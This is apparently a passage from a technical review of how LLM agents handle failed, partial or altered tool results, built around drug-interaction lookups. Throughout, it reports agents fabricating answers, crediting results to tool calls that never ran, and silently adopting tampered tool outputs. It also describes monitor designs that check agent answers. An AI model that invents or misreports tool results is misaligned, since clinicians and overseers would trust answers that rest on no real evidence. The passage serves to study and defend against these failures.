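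The line also worked in the standard prompts of three frameworks, though less well. For CrewAI, the worst of the three, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on topics held back for testing. More than 99% of the replies marked `FAILED` were honest reports of the failure, while nearly half of the replies without a status line contained a fabrication. A program could therefore withhold any reply that lacks the line.

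But every payload in this test was unusable, so a model that wrote `FAILED` every time and said nothing else would have scored perfectly. The test cannot show how often the line would make a model reject a good payload. The main results also cover only one model, which is now old, and the researchers compared the judge's labels with a human's on just 30 replies.

The instruction treats every empty result as a failure, so it would need to change before an interaction checker could use it. A third status, such as `NONE_LISTED`, could cover pairs that the editors reviewed without recording an interaction. If the payload contained enough information to justify that status, ordinary code could set it and the model would not have to judge it. Sethi and colleagues likewise propose turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model, but they have not tested this.

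### When only part of the data comes back

A status line is most likely to help if the model can see that something is wrong, but a payload with half the data missing may look complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* with 30 multi-step tasks using real files, small databases and a local web server. They made tools fail in nine ways and compared each final answer with the correct one. Every task had another route to the answer, so an agent could still succeed after a failure. The table covers 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

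| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

"Fabricated" here includes correct arithmetic on incomplete data. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum of $32,000 as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

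Partial data was the worst fault for every agent, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 16.4% for malformed output, the next worst. In some runs the partial-data fault left the reply unchanged, for instance because it had only one row, so the rate for data that is actually incomplete is probably higher. A separate experiment kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

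Signalled failures still caused problems in these longer tasks. Agents fabricated answers in 14.7% of runs with a timeout, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies after a timeout. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because an agent that looks for another route after an error has more chances to go wrong. The two studies also used different models, and Kaynar and colleagues count any confidently wrong answer as a fabrication.

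Kaynar and colleagues call the main problem "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeating the call would not have fixed the data in these tests, but the agent could have looked elsewhere or reported the problem.

A prompt that told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents had not detected that anything was missing. Without written reasoning, fabrication after partial data rose to 52%. The status line has not been tested on this kind of partial data, because the truncated replies in Sethi and colleagues' test broke off before the requested value and left an obvious gap.

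An interaction database could split a long result into pages, so that a lookup returns only part of the data. Suppose a patient's medicines have 14 recorded interactions and the first page holds ten. If one of the 14 is contraindicated and the order is unrelated to severity, the first page omits it 29% of the time (4/14). Code can catch this by comparing the number of entries returned with the total, if the database reports one.

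### Software that checks tools and answers

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second system that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's steps and can send it advice up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies these checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
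2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. If the task requires a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any output.
4. In the remaining cases, the language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

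After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version only asked the language model whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave fewer correct answers with the full monitor, though it also fabricated less often.

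When data was partial, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not intervene in 224 of 324 such runs. The incomplete rows produced no error to trigger the review, and an answer calculated from those rows passed the checks because it matched the data the agent had received.

This monitor, too, would have difficulty detecting a false "no interaction", because there is no severity or dose to look up in the payload. A version for medication lists could instead check that the log contains a valid reply for every pair of drugs.

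The closest clinical test involves patient records rather than drug interactions. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (*MedToolFault and MedGuard*, 2026) took tasks that each of nine model set-ups could solve when the tools worked, then added faults such as service errors, outdated results and another patient's data. Failure rates in the runs with faults ranged from 32.2% to 67.8% across the set-ups.

The researchers' remedy, MedGuard, sits between the agent and the tools, where it repeats failed reads, collects missing pages and checks that results belong to the right patient. (It is unrelated to the system of the same name that judges answers about medicines.) The remedy raised success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Written instructions were less reliable. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, success across all runs with faults was 70.0% without help, 69.4% with a written checklist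 and 92.2% with MedGuard.

MedGuard also hurt performance in one set of tasks by replacing detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Qwen3.5-9B then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732. An interaction tool should therefore pass on the error details an agent needs to correct its request, such as "unknown drug: simvastatn".

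Retrying a lookup is usually harmless, but an agent that retries an order may place it twice. Zhan and colleagues tested timeouts that occurred after the system had saved a record. When one model's software simply retried, it created a duplicate in 51 of 60 runs.

### Answers written before the tool runs

An answer can also describe a lookup that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. One tool checked drug interactions, but its drugs were made up.

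Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended with a result attributed to a tool when no tool had returned anything. The true rates may be higher, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The surrounding software caused most of this. In the simvastatin example, it would happen as follows:

1. The model writes a call to the interaction database as ordinary text.
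2. Nothing stops the model there, so it continues and writes a final answer with the result it expects.
3. The orchestrator, the program that should run the call, looks for a final answer first. It finds one and ends the run without contacting the database.

The doctor would probably still read that the two drugs are contraindicated, because the model has learned about this well-documented pair. For a newer drug, the expected result might be wrong, and the answer would look just as well supported. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs with no executed call, the model had written a call and a final answer together.

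Gurram suggests stopping the model as soon as it writes a call, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the orchestrator has not run. A third option is the model's built-in function calling, which separates tool calls from ordinary text. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with built-in calling.

Checking only the wording of an answer can hide the fact that the model never looked anything up. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program searched its answers for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the values they returned. The model had not used any tool in 94% of those runs.

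The models in Gurram's test are mostly old, and better software would remove many of these cases. Still, *ToolFailBench* (2026), which tested 19 models for four types of error, one of which is fabricated tool output, reports that the best model used tools without any of these errors in only 86.33% of cases.

### The same faults in an interaction lookup

None of these experiments used a real interaction database. The table applies their faults to one, with invented examples.

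| Fault | What the agent might receive | Possible wrong answer | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or server error | An error and no entry | A rating from memory, credited to the database | Retry, then mark the pair as unchecked |
| Access denied | An error because the hospital's licence has expired | The same | Alert staff; retrying will not help |
| Corrupted value | An entry with the severity `#Zx!!` | An invented severity | Accept only ratings on the database's own scale |
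| Hidden value | An entry with the advice replaced by `[REDACTED]` | Invented advice | Treat placeholders as missing data |
| Missing field | A list of side effects with no interaction field | "No interactions" | Require the interaction field |
| Outdated entry | A rating from an old edition | The old rating, presented as current | Check the edition and date |
| Empty list | No entries for a misspelled drug | "No interactions" | Require a list of recognised drugs |
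| Partial list | Ten of 14 interactions | A list presented as complete | Compare the entries with the total |
| Call never executed | Nothing | A result credited to the database | Look for the call and its reply in the log |

An outdated entry can be complete and plausible, so its date may be the only sign that it is outdated. If the call never ran, code can detect this only after the model has written its answer, but still before the doctor sees it. Code can check for the remaining faults before the model writes its answer, as long as the database reports totals and recognised names.

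The error rates from these experiments may not apply to drug lookups. A model can recall many common drug interactions from its training, whereas it cannot recall the balance of a fictional bank account. If the database fails, a rating from memory may be correct, and a doctor may need an answer before the database is working again. For clarithromycin and simvastatin, the agent could say that the lookup failed, that the combination is contraindicated as far as it knows, and that someone should confirm this in another source. The record should still show the pair as unchecked.

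## Lookups that return plausible but wrong information

A lookup can also run without any fault and return a complete entry that is wrong. Suppose someone attached the advice for rosuvastatin to simvastatin by mistake. A query about clarithromycin and simvastatin would then return this invented entry:

```json
{
  "ingredient": "clarithromycin",
  "affected_ingredient": "simvastatin",
  "severity": "minor",
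  "management": "No change needed."
}
```

The names match the query, the rating is on the database's scale, and no field is missing, so checks designed to catch failed lookups would find nothing wrong.

The model may also misread a correct entry. If it reads 100 micrograms of levothyroxine as 100 milligrams, the dose is a thousand times too high. *EHR-MCP* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with tools for reading hospital records. The model always chose a suitable tool but sometimes misread long or complex replies, for example when it had to find the latest entry in a patient's antibiotic history.

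### How often agents accept a wrong result

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark that measures how agents handle such errors. Its tasks are questions about small data tables, not drugs. In one, the agent must find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right answer, Store B with $450,000, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the name to Store A. The agent sees no error message, but the table is unchanged, so the agent could find the mistake by checking the rows.

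Each task runs twice, once with all results correct and once with one result altered. The main test gave 118 tasks to a GPT model in three software frameworks for building agents.

| Framework | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

Agents received the altered result in only 74% to 86% of runs, partly because some never called the targeted tool. The drop among agents that did receive it is therefore probably larger.

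A comparison of three models used 34 numerical tasks and 24 tasks about labels, definitions and evidence. The figures are averages across the three frameworks.

| Model | Numerical, unaltered | Numerical, altered | Labels and evidence, unaltered | Labels and evidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |

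Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted altered results best, but accuracy also depended on the framework. On numerical tasks with altered results, GPT-5.4-mini was right 32% of the time in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents.

Some errors were much harder to notice than others. The next table shows how often agents that saw a wrong result accepted it without noticing a problem or checking anything. The drug examples are invented.

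| Error | Adopted without a check | Similar error in a drug lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Number multiplied by a factor | 62% | A dose in the wrong unit |
| Result attached to the wrong name | 55% | A severity attached to the wrong pair |
| Treatment and control groups swapped | 50% | The two drugs' roles reversed |
| Outdated description of the data | 33% | An old drug label |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 22% | Search results that contain only warnings |
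| Meanings of two columns swapped | 0% | Severity and strength of evidence swapped |

A plausibility check can catch a dose that is a thousand times too high, but not a swapped name, because an incorrect rating of "minor" still looks normal. In one ToxicBench task, the tool attributed the treatment group's change of −0.145 to the control group. One agent repeated the error, while another went back to the rows and corrected it.

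The tables in the main test have at most 12 rows, so they are easy to recheck. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) is closer to medical practice. It gave agents misleading documents, such as a transfer letter that names the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung. Even with fixed rules and a language model checking the agents' actions, 17.4% of these cases ended in a serious error. Across all set-ups, agents opened the misleading document in about 83% of runs both with and without a serious error, so what they did after reading it probably mattered more.

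Someone who controls a tool can also deliberately alter its replies, and *ProbeID* (2026) found that ordinary task-success scores can stay perfect when this happens.

### A second attempt compared with explicit verification

Tao and Yin separately record whether an agent checked a result and what final answer it gave. Some agents checked and still gave the wrong answer. Counting tool calls would make these agents look careful, even though they give the user the same wrong answer as an agent that checked nothing.

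The study then compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks. In each run, the program altered only the first suitable result.

| Procedure | How it works | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The agent answers once | 89% |
| Plain second attempt | The agent starts again without seeing its first answer, and the second answer counts | 100% |
| Verification | The second attempt starts from the first answer, with instructions to distrust it and check the data | 90% |
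| Verification with a checklist | The same, with a list of things to check in both attempts, such as units, names and dates | 97% |

The plain second attempt did best, but this doesn't show that verification instructions are useless, because every call after the first altered result returned correct data, whatever the prompt told the agent to do. The automatic scoring also seems to have underrated verification. On a sample of 20 tasks, it marked 80% of the verified answers as correct, while two human judges accepted all of them, as they did all the answers from the plain second attempt. All three two-attempt procedures took about twice as long as a single attempt.

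A separate experiment with 24 tasks controlled what data the second attempt received. With correct data, plain second attempts were right in 48 of 48 runs, and reviews of the first answer were right in 47 of 48. When all the relevant data was wrong, both were right in 0 of 48. Accuracy depended on the quality of the new data, and it made almost no difference whether the instructions asked for a plain second attempt or a review.

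An agent also has to use the checks available to it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, altered one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81%. When the software made them review their work before submitting it, both solved every problem. When a verification tool was available but optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85% because the models seldom used it. Mandatory review also led each model to wrongly distrust a correct result in 1 of 31 problems.

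These results may not carry over to drug lookups. A model can work out that 2 × 3² − 2 is 16 even if it receives the wrong value, but it cannot calculate the severity of a drug interaction. In 11 of the 55 reviewed runs, the model repeated the same call and received the true value, because the fault occurred only once.

### Why asking the same source again may not help

Tao and Yin also tested recurring faults, in which the program altered each suitable result with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In 101 of the 1,572 runs of the three two-attempt procedures, agents adopted the wrong answer after a check. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data. When every suitable result was altered, no agent accepted a wrong result without checking, but 3% to 38% of those that saw one accepted it after checking, depending on the procedure and type of task.

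Repeating a lookup can expose a temporary fault in a drug database, but not a wrong entry. If a temporary fault corrupted one reply in 100 at random, two lookups would both return corrupted replies only once in 10,000 times, and if just one reply were corrupted, the two would differ. A wrong entry comes back every time, as would the advice about warfarin doses of 4,000 mg in DrugBank's sample payload if it were in the live database.

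Tao and Yin therefore distinguish three ways a check can be independent: it can avoid copying the first result, involve a new action such as another query, or use a different original source. None of the 133 tasks they examined for this offered a different original source, so ToxicBench cannot show how much one would help.

### When a reply contradicts the model's memory

The model's own knowledge can sometimes expose a wrong entry. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how models choose between their own knowledge and a document's contents. Their 1,294 questions included 249 about drug doses, taken from the medical reference UpToDate. The researchers changed the answer in each document, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10.

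GPT-4o adopted a wrong document's answer 61% of the time when its own answer was right, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Both followed a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong.

Models resisted large errors better than small ones. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when given a document that listed that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg. A model might therefore reject 4,000 mg of warfarin but accept 7.5 mg where the correct dose is 5 mg.

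Models were also less likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the model's answers with and without the document, comparing its confidence in each with its usual confidence under that condition. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of all cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%. In a drug checker, the second error could mean discarding a correct warning.

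### Newer tests of tool and memory conflicts

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for tools instead of documents. The researchers asked models 542 general factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool result that they had made right or wrong. The table covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model's own answer | Tool result | What the models did |
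|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Adopted the right answer in 86.0% to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's wrong answer in 78.4% to 86.0% |

Two annotators read 120 replies to wrong tool results, and none mentioned a conflict. A doctor reading them would not learn that the model had first reached a different answer. A single test of a 70-billion-parameter model had a similar result, with the model keeping its right answer in only 21% of cases.

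Attempts to fix this often replaced one error with another. When told to judge which source was more likely to be right, a small Llama model kept its right answers 32 percentage points more often. But it followed correct tool results 9 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 54 points less often. Training on examples helped Google's Gemma keep its right answers 17 points more often and follow correct tool results 6 points more often. The same training made a Mistral model keep its right answers 42 points more often but follow correct tool results 28 points less often.

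Larger commercial models also follow false information in their prompts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these rates fell to 85% and 84%. Many of the facts were obscure, so the figures don't measure how often the false sentence replaced an answer the model would otherwise have gotten right.

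On biomedical questions, incorrect information can lower a model's accuracy more than correct information raises it. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a correct document raised the accuracy of the medical model Meditron3-8B by 8.7 points, while an incorrect one lowered it by 21.6 points. At those rates, more than about 71% of documents would have to be correct (21.6 / 30.3) to improve accuracy overall. An edited drug database should easily meet that threshold, but an open web search might not.

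Models may accept even absurd evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with made-up words, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions as from the original reports. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. The models were asked what "these studies" showed, so the task partly required summarising them at face value. A doctor's question to a drug checker can likewise lead the model to take database entries at face value if the prompt restricts its answers to the database.

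### Outdated entries

An outdated entry is likely to look plausible because it was once correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, 87 of them in medicine. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but a single outdated document made it answer 74 of those incorrectly.

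The prompt can make a model more likely to replace a correct answer with wrong information from a document. In a comparison of two small models, an outdated document overturned 37% of Qwen's correct answers and 30% of Llama's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the rates rose to 75% and 66%.

Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same in 50 of the cases and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models rarely adjusted their answers. But if the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

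A lookup result should include an entry's publication year and whether a newer edition has replaced it. For example, an agent that receives the French Thesaurus's 2019 entry for paroxetine with tramadol should also receive a field stating that the 2020 edition replaced it.

### Always deferring and sometimes overriding

A model that always defers to the database repeats the database's errors. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a statistical tool that sorts research papers into subjects. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the tool 98% to 99% of the time, compared with about 60% for a much smaller version. The tool could return a score showing when its answer was likely to be wrong, but this took a separate call, and the larger agent made only one call in 83% of cases. A drug database should therefore send its evidence grade and any known doubts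 in the same response as the rating.

A model that overrides the database may discard a correct warning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 attempts at maths problems. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and a tool's result, and in over half of the conflicts the model relied on its own reasoning. Models may rely on their own reasoning more in maths than for drug interactions because they can work through a maths problem but can only recall or infer an interaction.

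### When disagreement should trigger another lookup

A system does not have to choose between memory and the database immediately. It can use a disagreement as a reason to consult another source. The following example uses invented figures for 100,000 drug pairs:

- 5% of the pairs are dangerous.
- From memory, the model flags 90% of the dangerous pairs and 10% of the harmless ones.
- The database flags 98% of the dangerous pairs and 1% of the harmless ones.
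- The model and the database make their errors independently.

If the model flags a pair and the database doesn't, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the pair is dangerous:

(0.05 × 0.90 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.95%

| Memory | Database | Dangerous pairs | Harmless pairs | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 4,410 | 95 | 97.9% |
| No flag | Flag | 490 | 855 | 36.4% |
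| Flag | No flag | 90 | 9,405 | 0.95% |
| No flag | No flag | 10 | 84,645 | 0.01% |

In the second row, a model that overrode the database would discard 490 correct warnings. In the third row, a model that always deferred to the database would miss 90 dangerous pairs, while one that always relied on its memory would raise 9,405 false alarms.

If the system checked the third row in a second database that was equally accurate and fully independent, that check would flag 88 of the 90 dangerous pairs and 94 of the harmless ones. A flag would raise the chance of danger from 0.95% to 48%, which is high enough to involve a pharmacist. Without a flag, the chance would fall to 0.02%. In the second row, another flag would raise the chance from 36% to 98%, and without one it would fall to about 1%.

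Suppose again that a missed dangerous interaction causes 10,000 units of harm. Ignoring the harm from false alarms, a second lookup prevents about 93 units on average in the third row, where memory and database disagree, but only 1.2 in the fourth, where neither flags the pair. If doing the lookup is as burdensome as 10 units of harm, perhaps because a person has to do it, the system should make it in the third row but not in the fourth.

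The rule works less well with a model that warns too often. If the model flagged 40% of harmless pairs, the third row would contain about 38% of all pairs, and only 0.24% of those would be dangerous.

The model should also answer from memory before it sees the database result, ideally in a separate run. Ordinary code can then compare the two. A model that sees the result first will often adopt it without mentioning that it would have answered differently.

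### Choosing an independent source

When a database entry contradicts the model's memory, the system should check its own query before consulting another source. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists wrong inputs, misread output and outdated tool data among the causes of such conflicts. If the agent looked up pravastatin instead of simvastatin, the entry and the model's memory may both be right.

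Products with different names may use the same data, as UpToDate and Lexicomp do, so checking one against the other would mostly repeat the first lookup. In the example, a second "no interaction" result would leave the chance of danger at 0.95% if the second database were an exact copy of the first. The chance would fall to about 0.5% if the second database had copied half of its entries from the first, and to 0.02% if it were fully independent. Even databases with separate editors can rely on the same evidence, so a hospital should find out which sources each one uses.

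A second language model is not a fully independent source either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The effect was stronger for more accurate models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap when models checked other agents' work, with the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapping by only 16% to 21%. A second model may therefore catch a misread database result, but it is less likely to correct a false claim about a drug that both models learned from the same text.

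If the second source contradicts the first, a language model may play down the conflict. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), models classified 35% of the real conflicts between sources as merely apparent. This is another reason to show the doctor both entries.

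## Checking the answer against the evidence

After the model drafts an answer, software or a second model can compare the answer's claims with the payloads in the log. This grounding check can cover four questions. The examples below are invented, except for the potassium warning.

| Question | Example of a failure | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited record exist? | The answer cites entry 4471, but no payload contains an entry with that number | Ordinary code |
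| Does the record contain what the answer reports? | The entry has "contraindicated", but the answer has "use with caution" | Code for ratings, doses and quotations; a language model or a person for reworded text |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The entry covers simvastatin, but the answer rules out every statin | A language model or a person |
| Does the record apply to this patient? | The warning makes sense for potassium tablets, but the patient is receiving an infusion | Code, a model or a person with access to the patient's record |

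An answer can pass some of these checks and fail others. In TxAgent's fluoxetine trace, the labels were real, but the inference that the contraindication covered fluoxetine was the weak point. Code that compared only drug names and label sections would not have detected this problem.

A grounding check also examines only the claims in the answer, so it can miss omissions. If the payload lists three interactions and the answer mentions two, every claim in the answer may still be supported. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, cites a study in which model judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were near chance on omissions. Code can catch some omissions by listing every D or X entry in the payload and checking that the answer names both drugs in each.

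### Records that exist and records that don't

Code can catch an invented record by looking up its identifier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, asked several systems what activity the chemical database ChEMBL lists for the heart drug amiodarone against the protein EGFR. ChEMBL lists none. Biomni, a biomedical agent, gave a concentration of 10.0 micromolar and cited activity number 60162, which does not exist. The unit, the cell line and the value were all plausible.

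An answer can be wrong even when it comes from a real record, because the record may not match the question. In another question, the systems had to search the FDA's side-effect database for the number of reports of nausea after taking atenolol, a blood pressure drug. The correct figure was 7,618. An agent called DeepEvidence answered 5,016,555, which is the number of nausea reports for all drugs combined. That number did come from the database, so searching for it in the tool's output would not catch the error. The check also has to confirm that the record concerns atenolol.

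### Quotations that support only part of a claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a genuine quotation supports the claim next to it. They asked 14 models 222 invented questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, not about drug databases, and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Code checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported every part of the claim.

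| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims whose quotation supports every part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never quoted something irrelevant. When it failed, it usually added a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Less often, models turned "should" into "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to all patients. The equivalent in an interaction check would be applying a warning about simvastatin to all statins.

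Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search those sections again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low score therefore reflects incomplete quoting more than false claims, but a doctor who saw only the quotation could not have told the two apart. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but did not eliminate the problem. Interaction entries are often short, so a drug checker could avoid much of this problem by showing the whole entry beside the answer.

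The result also depends on how much of the source the checker is given. *Med-V1* (2026) compares claims in guidelines with the abstracts of the papers they cite. Its human reviewers needed a "not enough information" category because the support could be in the full text. A checker given only an interaction's rating and summary likewise could not judge a claim that comes from the full monograph.

### Evidence for a different patient

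The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives an example of an answer that cites a real guideline for the wrong patient. The answer recommends a statin to someone with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendation excludes people with levels above 190. A statin may well be right for this patient, but the cited guideline doesn't support prescribing one.

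A checker given only the answer and the guideline's conclusion will miss the mismatch. It also needs the patient's cholesterol level and the guideline's limits. For drug interactions, it could compare the patient's record with the dependencies in a Lexidrug entry, such as kidney function or the form of the drug. If the record lacks one of these facts, the check is incomplete and the system should request the missing information.

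### DrugClaw's evidence records

DrugClaw is an agent that makes its answers easier to check by attaching structured evidence to them. It runs on GPT-5-mini and has interfaces to 57 drug resources, including FDA labels, side-effect reports, ChEMBL and DrugBank. Each item of evidence contains a source, a location within it, the type of evidence, an exact excerpt, the claim it supports and a confidence score. An invented item for the simvastatin question might look like this:

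```json
{
  "source": "FDA label",
  "locator": "simvastatin, contraindications",
  "kind": "label section",
  "snippet": "Contraindicated with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, e.g. clarithromycin.",
  "claim": "The patient should not take simvastatin with clarithromycin.",
  "confidence": 0.95
}
```

Code can use the source and location to find the record and confirm that it contains the excerpt. A model or a person then only has to compare the excerpt with the claim.

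In its more thorough "graph" mode, DrugClaw also judges whether it has enough evidence. After drafting an answer, GPT-5-mini gives it a sufficiency score from 0 to 1. It considers whether

- every part of the question has evidence
- every number and dose comes from a record
- the sources are authoritative
- the records agree with one another
- the answer addresses the clinical decision.

The score after each round is

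r = ρ − λ × max(0, r_previous − ρ)

where ρ is the model's new rating and λ sets a penalty for doing worse than in the previous round. In practice, the software replaces the penalty with a simpler rule and stops searching when the rating falls. If the score is below 0.7, DrugClaw searches again, for at most two rounds in total. If it is still too low, DrugClaw tries a web search and rewrites the answer.

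The same model writes the answer and scores it, so it may miss its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not tune the 0.7 threshold or test other values. But the score seems to identify difficult questions. DrugClaw resorted to a web search on 24% of the test questions, and its citations on those questions matched the reference sources much less often.

### What DrugAudit measures

Wang and colleagues tested DrugClaw on DrugAudit, their own set of 3,772 questions drawn from eight drug databases. None of its nine question types is specifically about drug interactions. To create each item, the researchers queried a database through a live interface from DrugClaw's own collection, kept the reply as the reference answer and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question to fit it.

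The reference answers therefore come from the same kinds of database that DrugClaw searches, through the same kind of interface. If an interface returned an outdated or incorrect record, DrugClaw could repeat the error and receive full marks. The test measures how well DrugClaw finds and reports the expected record, but not whether the record is true. The test also favours DrugClaw over agents that search elsewhere.

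DrugClaw's primary-source rate was 0.918 in graph mode. This is an average of weights, so it does not mean that 91.8% of citations were to primary sources. A citation to an FDA label, a side-effect report or a research paper counts as 1.0, one to a curated database such as DrugBank as 0.7, and one to a secondary collection as 0.5. This ranking is questionable for interaction checking because it gives a database of unverified side-effect reports more weight than an entry in which editors have assessed the evidence.

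Its faithfulness rate was 0.887 in the faster "linear" mode, which retrieves evidence once and does not score the result, and 0.852 in graph mode. A citation counts as faithful if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It names the same database as the reference answer, or an accepted source for that database.
- Its excerpt shares at least two significant words with the reference excerpt.
- Its excerpt shares at least two significant words with the reference answer.

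If the reference answer is "Clarithromycin is contraindicated with simvastatin", a citation with the excerpt "Clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin" would pass because both contain the two drug names. The measure checks only that a citation is on the right topic, not that it supports the claim. *MedProbeBench* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a language model accepts a citation only if the source supports the specific assertion, such as a percentage or a treatment outcome.

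Without any tools, GPT-5-mini scored 0.817 for primary sources and 0.815 for faithfulness. It could name suitable databases from memory, and these averages leave out questions where it cited nothing. A high score on either measure therefore does not prove that a model looked anything up.

The difference in correct answers was larger. With half credit for partly correct answers, GPT-5-mini alone scored 0.268, GPT-5 alone 0.401, and DrugClaw 0.656 in linear mode and 0.685 in graph mode. But these scores exclude answers for which the judge model produced no readable verdict, which made up 30% of answers in linear mode and 47% in graph mode. Counting them all as wrong would give DrugClaw its lowest possible scores, about 0.46 in linear mode and 0.37 in graph mode, which would put graph mode below GPT-5 alone. The true scores are probably higher.

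DrugClaw also could not reliably combine the good records it had. On 50 questions that required linking a drug to its target and then to a disease, it scored about 0.06 in both modes, compared with 0.67 for DeepEvidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to DeepEvidence's wider access to research literature.

### Credit for refusing to answer

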